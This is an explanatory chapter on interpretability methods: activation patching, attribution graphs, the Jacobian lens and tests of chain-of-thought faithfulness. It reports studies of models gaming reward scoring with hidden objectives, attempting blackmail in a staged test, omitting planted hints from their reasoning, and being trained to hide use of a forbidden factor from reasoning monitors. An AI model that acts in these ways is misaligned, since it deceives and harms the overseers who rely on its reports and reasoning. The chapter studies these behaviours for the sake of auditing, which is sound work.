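Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. It works best with two inputs that differ in a single detail. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such a pair in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku:

- Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is
- Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is

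The right answers are Austin and Sacramento. Neither sentence names the state, so the model may work out "Texas" or "California" as a step on the way, or it may have memorised a direct link from the city to the answer. To see where the relevant information sits, a researcher can:

1. Run the Oakland sentence and save the activations at every layer and token.
2. Run the Dallas sentence and record the model's scores for "Austin" and "Sacramento".
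3. Run the Dallas sentence again, but at one layer and one token, overwrite the activations with those saved from the same place in the Oakland run.
4. Let the later layers finish, and record the two scores again.
5. Repeat this for every other layer and token.

Let d be the score for "Sacramento" minus the score for "Austin". In an invented example, d is −4 for the Dallas sentence, +4 for the Oakland sentence and +2 for the Dallas sentence after a patch. The patch has produced (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 75 percent, of the full change.

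Some of these patches are bound to work. Overwriting the word "Dallas" before the first layer is the same as typing "Oakland", and overwriting the last token, "is", after the last layer pastes in the other answer. Patches between these two points are more informative. If patching the city's name stops working halfway through the network, and patching "is" starts working at about the same depth, the information has probably moved from one token to the other there.

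Even a patch that works perfectly could have carried "Oakland", "California" or "Sacramento", since all three lead to the same answer. The researcher can distinguish them by pasting the same activations into a different question, such as one about the state's governor. If the answer becomes the governor of California, the patch carried more than the name of a capital.

### Backup components and unnatural activations

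A network can use a part even if removing that part changes little. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found that some attention heads, which move information between tokens, copied "Mary" to the output. When they switched these heads off, backup heads took over much of the copying.

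Removing a unit may leave a network's output unchanged, even if the unit normally contributes to it, because another unit can compensate. Suppose a signal for arrears has strength 2. Unit A contributes the full signal, and unit B contributes max(0, 2 − A), which is whatever A leaves out. Normally A contributes 2 and B contributes 0. If a researcher removes A, B contributes 2 and the output stays the same. A researcher who tested only A would wrongly conclude that the network ignores arrears.

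An intervention can also have a large but misleading effect if it puts the network in a state that no real input produces. In Mistral-7B's ring of months, for example, replacing the activation for June with the average of all 12 would put it near the centre, where no month lies. If the output changed, the cause could be the loss of June or the unnatural activation. Copying activations from a real run is safer, but the combination can still be unnatural because the rest of the network is processing the original prompt about Dallas.

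Researchers often push activations even further from their normal values. To suppress a feature, Lindsey and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its original strength, although such features never fall below zero in an ordinary run. Interventions this strong need a comparison with equally large changes in random directions. If the random changes disrupt the output just as much, researchers have learned little about the concept.

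### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues traced GPT-2's handling of the Mary and John sentences to a circuit (a set of connected components) of 26 attention heads. The version they studied has only 144 heads, so they could test many of them individually. Testing features one by one is impractical in a large model described by millions of them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which researchers calculate to propose a circuit before testing it with interventions.

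The method starts with a transcoder, which imitates part of a network using more readable features. The researchers used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the activations at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. They then proceed as follows:

1. They replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder.
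2. For one prompt, they add error terms that make up the difference between the two networks, and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The substitute now gives exactly the model's output on that prompt.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output. These contributions are the edges of the graph.
4. They prune the graph. With the usual settings, this removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour the graph explained.
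5. They label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and test the proposed circuit by changing those features in the original model.

Feature s contributes aₛ × w to feature t, where aₛ is the strength of s and w is the total weight of the direct paths from s to t. If the "Texas" feature has strength 2 and a weight of 0.6 to the "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1.2. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input.

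For the Dallas sentence, the graph showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to "say a capital". Both led to "say Austin". Another path went directly from "Dallas" to the answer, so the model seems to have used reasoning and memory together.

Interventions gave evidence for the main paths. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" produced answers that were not capitals. When the researchers suppressed "Texas" and switched on the "California" features they had found with the Oakland sentence, the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps with places that are not American states required activating the new features more strongly, possibly because those features fit less naturally into the circuit.

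The researchers also used the method to find planning in poetry. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features at the line break and switching on a feature for "green" changed the likely last word of the second line. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model may not always plan or because the transcoder may have missed the plan.

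### How far to trust a graph

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, and even those captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Part of the gap comes from the substitute network. When Ameisen and colleagues ran it without error terms for a small 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token as the original 50 percent of the time on a test that left out the easiest predictions. With the error terms the match is perfect, but only because they contain everything the transcoder got wrong, and nobody can interpret them. Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap, because the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

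The two networks can produce the same output on a prompt but compute it differently. A cross-layer transcoder, in particular, can skip steps that the model performs. Suppose the model computes "Texas" at layer 5 and "Austin" at layer 10. A single transcoder feature for "Dallas and capital" could read layer 5 and write "Austin" directly at layer 10. Training rewards this shortcut because it uses fewer active features, but the graph would show one step instead of the model's two.

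Some of the tests are also weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that the direct effects before that layer match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output, so the switch to "Sacramento" is better evidence than a feature fading where the graph predicted it would.

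### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, an inspection method that does not need millions of features. The lens translates the activations at any layer into a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to say, now or later.

It reads the residual stream, the running list of activations for each token to which every layer adds its results. If someone changes this list slightly at layer ℓ and token t, the lists at the final layer also change, both at that token and at later ones. A table of numbers called a Jacobian records how much each final activation changes per unit of change in each earlier one. The researchers average these tables over many tokens and 1,000 prompts:

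J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for all t′ ≥ t

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the one at the last layer and token t′. To read an activation h_ℓ, they calculate

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, W_U is the table that turns final activations into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The lens replaces all the remaining layers with a single multiplication by J_ℓ.

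Averaging removes effects that are specific to one context. Slightly strengthening "spider" in the activations might make "eight" more likely in a riddle about legs, or "spray" more likely on a page about pests. But in many contexts it makes the word "spider" more likely at some point in the text, so that effect remains after averaging.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and treats every layer as if it were the last. *J-Space* (2026), an independent article, compared it with the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens revealed the intermediate step earlier in this case, but one example cannot show which method is better in general.

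### Swapping a spider for an ant

Each word in the lens has a direction in the residual stream. To swap two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues measure how strongly an activation points along each concept's direction, exchange the two values and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6.

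On 50 similar questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 70 percent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent with the smaller Haiku 4.5. To test whether one representation served several purposes, the researchers replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China" in questions about the capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to match. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens.

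Another experiment tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of the activation. For 90 questions, the researchers built a representation of the intermediate concept without using the lens, and split it into a part made of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it gave the predicted answer in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 percent, which fell to 6 percent when the researchers held the lens directions at their original values. Much of the remainder's effect therefore seems to have come from later layers converting it back into lens directions.

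### Concepts that are present but unused

The clearest evidence that a visible concept may have no effect comes from an experiment with Spanish passages that never name the language. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude several tasks based on these passages, and the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in every task. They then replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" in the question's tokens. The model now said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

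The results were similar across eight passages. They show that the model continued the text without relying on the copy of "Spanish" that the lens had revealed. The model still had access to the original text, so continuing it may require knowledge of Spanish.

The lens can also miss information that a model is using. When Claude continued text with lines of a regular width, it broke lines in roughly the right place, which requires keeping track of their length. Yet the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers had no effect. When the researchers asked Claude for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65.

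To test how well the model works without these representations, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to say next, to avoid just blocking the answer. Removing directions across the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and extracting answers from a text was nearly unaffected. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

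The lens might therefore help the city office explain an estimate that depends on combining several facts in a file. It would be less useful if the model had learned a quick association between certain phrases and high risk, because that association might never pass through the representations that the lens reads.

### Limits and outside criticism

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words, which a reader has to connect. The list also does not show how its concepts relate, so a reader who sees "landlord", "tenant" and "threat" cannot tell from it who threatened whom. Gurnee and colleagues add that some lists make no sense to them and that the lens produces mostly noise in the first third of the network. They do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model,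 because a harmful behaviour that training has reinforced enough may run without the representations the lens detects.

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives some access to it. But he expects many false positives and thinks the lens will be better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them.

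Nanda also questions some of the interventions. The lens directions are only approximate, so removing one may leave part of the concept behind. A stronger intervention removes more of the concept but also amplifies the error in the direction. Results are harder to interpret when the model writes a long answer. When Anthropic removed words such as "fake" and "fictional" from a model's activations in a staged scenario, the model sometimes attempted blackmail. It may have stopped recognising the test, as Anthropic suggests, or the intervention may have made it less likely to write those words and so changed the course of its answer.

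His most interesting objection about the two-step questions is that the direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus a general direction for "capital city". Swapping "France" would then change the answer directly, even if the model never took two steps. Gurnee and colleagues have a good reply for Claude, where swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer. If both swaps had acted directly on the answer, they should have taken effect at the same depth.

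Nanda and two colleagues tried to repeat the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. They report reproducing the central claims, including the translation experiments, though with generally weaker results. For two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate, so their test could not rule out the objection. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. Nanda suggests that his team may have made a mistake or Qwen may be less capable. Until someone checks, it is unclear how far the poetry and arithmetic findings extend beyond Claude.

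### Blind tests with planted flaws

Researchers who explain a model they already understand may see what they expect. A blind test, in which one group plants a flaw and another has to find it, can reduce this risk. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring used in its training. For example, the model added chocolate to unsuitable recipes because it had learned that the scoring system favoured this.

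Four teams looked for the flaw without knowing what it was. Three had access to the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for interpretability itself. The successful teams also used the training data and ordinary conversations with the model, so the comparison cannot show how much examining the model's internals helped. Also, only one team had restricted access. If one of the four teams was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one.

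The Jacobian lens has had some success with similar models. Gurnee and colleagues report that the lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit biases in a scoring system, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code. But they knew these models had been tampered with. Nanda was impressed by the scoring example, although he warns that planting a flaw can make the subject of the extra training unusually prominent in the model. A flaw that arises by accident during normal training may be much harder to detect.

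Gurnee's team also gave the lens to an AI agent that investigated models automatically. According to Nanda, the agent did moderately better with the lens than with sparse autoencoders in some settings, but much worse at detecting reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. The correct answers came partly from another interpretability method whose reliability he also doubts. A blind test in which teams differed only in their access to the lens would be much more convincing.

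### How much has an explanation, and at what cost

Nobody has a credible figure for how much of a leading model's computation researchers can explain, but it is clearly a small part. The success rate of a quarter is the share of prompts that yielded a successful graph, and each of those graphs left most of the computation unexplained. The rate was also measured on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024. The lens works on larger and newer models, but the representations it reads never account for more than 10 percent of the variance in their activations. Variance is a poor measure of importance, since the swaps show that this small share can have a large effect on an answer, but most of the network's activity is still outside what the lens can read.

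These methods require very different amounts of computation and human work. A cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computation to train, though researchers can reuse it for any number of prompts. Even after pruning, the graph they have to read can contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The lens doesn't need a trained dictionary like the transcoder. Fitting it takes roughly one run of back-propagation per prompt for each activation in the residual stream. With 5,000 activations, that is 5 million runs for 1,000 prompts, but only 125,000 for the 25 prompts that Nanda's team used. The team also used four prompts to fit a rough version for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight high-end chips.

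Access is often a bigger obstacle than cost, because none of these methods works through a company's website or ordinary programming interface. Outsiders can apply them to open-weight models, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations have replicated and extended attribution graphs. Anthropic has released code for the lens and an online demonstration on open-weight models. To examine Claude, an auditor would need Anthropic to grant access or run the tests.

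The city office can patch its own 481-parameter network without any of this. The network has 24 hidden units, so testing each one on all 2,000 tenancies takes 48,000 short runs. The larger model that reads caseworkers' notes would have to be open-weight for the office to test whether the "dispute with the landlord" feature affects its estimates. If the office could reach the model only through a website, it could rewrite the notes and compare the answers, but it could not switch off the feature.

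## A model's written reasoning as an explanation

The office can have a language model write out its reasoning before it gives an estimate, even when using the model through a website. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. People readily treat it as an explanation because it is in plain language and seems to show how the model got its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did so.

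### Steps the model needs

Suppose a caseworker's notes say that a family whose rent is $900 a month missed three payments and has since paid back $250 twice. To find the debt, the model has to multiply 900 by 3, multiply 250 by 2 and subtract. It computes each token with a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it writes anything. Once it has written "2,700", the computation for later tokens can use that number instead of deriving it again. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes the written tokens as external memory. In one counting task, part of the network uses the earlier "Step 4" to produce "Step 5".

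If the model works this way, the text is part of the computation, and changing 2,700 to 2,400 should lower the final debt from $2,200 to $1,900. But the model might instead reach "high risk" as soon as it processes the word "arrears", and only then write sensible reasons for it. Both processes could produce the same text, so a reader cannot tell from the text which one occurred.

Written reasoning can also be necessary for a model to reach its answer without being a good description of how it did so. According to the survey, extra tokens can help even when they are meaningless, because each one gives the network another pass through its layers.

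In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how much the written steps matter. They altered one step of the reasoning Google's Gemma 2 9B had given for questions it answered correctly, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue.

| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Wrong answers after the change |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General and specialist knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
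| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the school problems, the model nearly always reached the right answer despite the error, usually without mentioning it. On hard arithmetic with several steps, altering a number led to a wrong answer 64.5 percent of the time. Some of these wrong answers may be ordinary mistakes unrelated to the altered step. Still, the pattern suggests that written steps are most informative when the model could not have solved the problem without them.

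*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that writing out the reasoning helped substantially only with mathematical, logical or algorithmic problems. The office's debt calculation is one of these, but much of its other work, such as judging how much strain a family is under, probably isn't.

### Planted hints

To find out whether a chain of thought omits something that influenced the answer, researchers plant the influence themselves. The office could do this in three steps:

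1. Give the model a family's file and record its answer, such as "high risk".
2. Add the sentence "A senior caseworker believes the risk is low" and run the model again.
3. If the answer changes to "low risk", check whether the reasoning mentions the caseworker.

The disclosure rate is the share of such changed answers for which the text mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added cues to prompts, such as an expert's supposed answer. The cues changed the models' answers but did not appear in their reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought. Young reports disclosure rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

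Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, using the same six kinds of hint. One kind put the hinted answer first in the list of options. The table shows the disclosure rates for the other five, measured by two automatic methods.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword search, then three other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
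| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint probably exists because the keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Rates also varied between models, from 39.7 to 89.9 percent by Claude's judgement, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice the figure from 2025. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and updates to the model may explain the difference. A disclosure rate therefore describes a particular combination of model, hint and judge, and is not a general measure of honesty.

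Chance can distort the rate too. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers to the same input. If 20 percent of answers switched to the hinted option, but 3 percent of all answers would have switched by chance, about one in seven of the cases counted as "influenced" would be coincidences, with no influence to disclose. Young turned off random sampling, which reduces this problem, but even an irrelevant extra sentence can change an answer.

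People who see only the final answer learn even less. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4 percent of the cases where a model gave the hinted answer, such words appeared only in the reasoning. In 11.8 percent, they appeared in neither text. The search is crude because words like "consistent" and "evaluation" can appear by chance in thousands of tokens of reasoning. But one model, GPT-OSS-120B, used hint-related words in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers, a difference that is hard to explain by chance.

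### Whether an omission is a false report

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that fails the hint test may be incomplete rather than false, because any short text has to leave out most of what a network computes. Similarly, a caseworker's explanation of a decision is incomplete but not false if she cites a family's arrears and leaves out the colleague's remark that made her look at them again.

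Their best evidence comes from separating a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning text. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10 percent without the hint. If adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning text raises the probability to 25 percent, the direct effect is 15 points. If leaving out the hint but pasting in the reasoning the model wrote with it gives 30 percent, the effect through the text is 20 points. In their experiments with a professor's hint, three small models all showed a clear effect through the text, even when the text did not appear to mention the professor.

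However, their automatic judge detected only 31 percent of the real mentions, so some of the texts may have disclosed the hint after all. The team repeated two of its other tests on texts without hint-related words, and its conclusions held.

Another of their results is less convincing because it relies on repeated sampling, and a tenant gets only one explanation. When they sampled a small model's reasoning 16 times per question, the chance that at least one text mentioned the professor was close to 90 percent. A model that mentioned the professor in only 13 percent of independent attempts would reach the same figure.

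For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave models mathematics problems they had repeatedly failed, together with harder-to-use clues. One clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a sentence. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without writing out some reasoning. Only three of the resulting texts plausibly failed both to show the main steps and to mention the clue. Many texts never acknowledged using a clue, but a reader could tell from the steps. The models were from 2025, and the unusual prompt METR used to get them to rely on the clues may have made disclosure more likely.

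Some written reasoning contains false statements, although the objection is right that leaving out a hint does not make the rest of the text false. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models wrote that they saw no hint in the question while following one. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. One warning sign is a model that gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different justification each time. For example, it might agree that the first of two families is at greater risk, and then agree that the second is.

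An omission can also matter as much as a falsehood, for instance if the model's written reasoning mentions only a family's arrears when the decision depended on the district code.

### Explanations as predictions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid the question of what a text should mention. They reason that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. In their test, a second model sees the first model's answer about one person, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and predicts its answer about a slightly different person. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

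(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and A₁ the share with it. If accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent, the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, explanations removed 11 to 37 percent of prediction errors. They helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain some information specific to the model that wrote them. But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations misled all five models making the predictions. For instance, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not intervening, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

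### What training does to the text

Most training of reasoning models rewards the final answer, so nothing directly keeps the reasoning readable. Young notes that DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model without first showing it examples of good reasoning, and that the model mixed languages and wrote text that was hard to follow.

Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can make that reasoning a less reliable explanation. Suppose the office trains a language model to predict evictions and, to discourage it from using the district, deducts 10 points whenever its reasoning mentions the district. Using the district raises the accuracy score from 75 to 80. The model then scores 70 if it uses the district and mentions it in its reasoning, 75 if it does neither, and 80 if it uses the district without mentioning it, so training favors hiding the use of the district.

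| What the model does | Accuracy score | Deduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the district and mentions it | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| Does not use the district | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Uses the district without mentioning it | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Training strengthens whatever earns the highest total, which here means using the district without mentioning it in the text. The office would then see no mention of the district in the reasoning and might conclude that it had solved the problem. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites research by Baker and colleagues for the same concern, that penalising certain content in the reasoning can remove the evidence of a behaviour without stopping it.

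Rewarding disclosure is not an easy solution either. Zaman and Srivastava warn that training models to mention planted hints may teach them to do so without ensuring that the rest of their written reasoning matches their computation.

### The newest models

The tests described so far used models that are no longer the newest, and developers' reports suggest that written reasoning is becoming a less dependable record. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies and Bearman reviewed what three leading developers had published by mid-October. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still readable and informative. Anthropic's tests still found unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in its more powerful models. None of the three published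 a full set of faithfulness tests, and their methods differ too much for a reliable comparison.

Changes in model design may add to the problem. News reports said Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

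### Comparison with other explanations

| Explanation | Cost | Who can read it | How to check that it is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The computing time to generate the text | Anyone who receives the full text | Add hints, alter steps or predict answers to similar cases |
| Curves of an additive model | Almost nothing once the model exists | Anyone with some guidance | No separate check, because the curves are the model |
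| Attribution scores | Dozens to thousands of extra calculations per case | Anyone, though the scores are easy to misread | Change the inputs and run the model again |
| Features and attribution graphs | Training a second network, plus specialists' time | Specialists with access to the model's activations | Change the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted |

Written reasoning is easy to produce but takes time to read. In Young's experiments, its typical length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, depending on the model. At the upper end, a caseworker would need about 12 minutes per family to read the text, or 20 hours for 100 families. Circuit tracing takes far more work per case, and Jia and Mu note that researchers have applied it only to individual examples. However, it can distinguish real computation from rationalisation, and the Jacobian lens can show concepts that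 the text omits.

Users cannot always read a model's full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives users of its reasoning models only summaries. Li, Ma and colleagues warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) that a summary can drop hesitations and corrections and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was.

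Even the full text of a model's reasoning may be hard to judge. Li and colleagues asked a panel of three language models to label another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and gave the panel the reference answers. The panel was right 42 percent of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have been right 53 percent of the time. Two human experts agreed with each other far more often than the panel agreed with either of them.

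Caseworkers can check the reasoning more easily when it refers to facts in the file. If the reasoning lists the family's debt as $2,700 but the notes add up to $2,200, a caseworker can spot and correct the mistake without knowing whether the model used the $2,700 figure.
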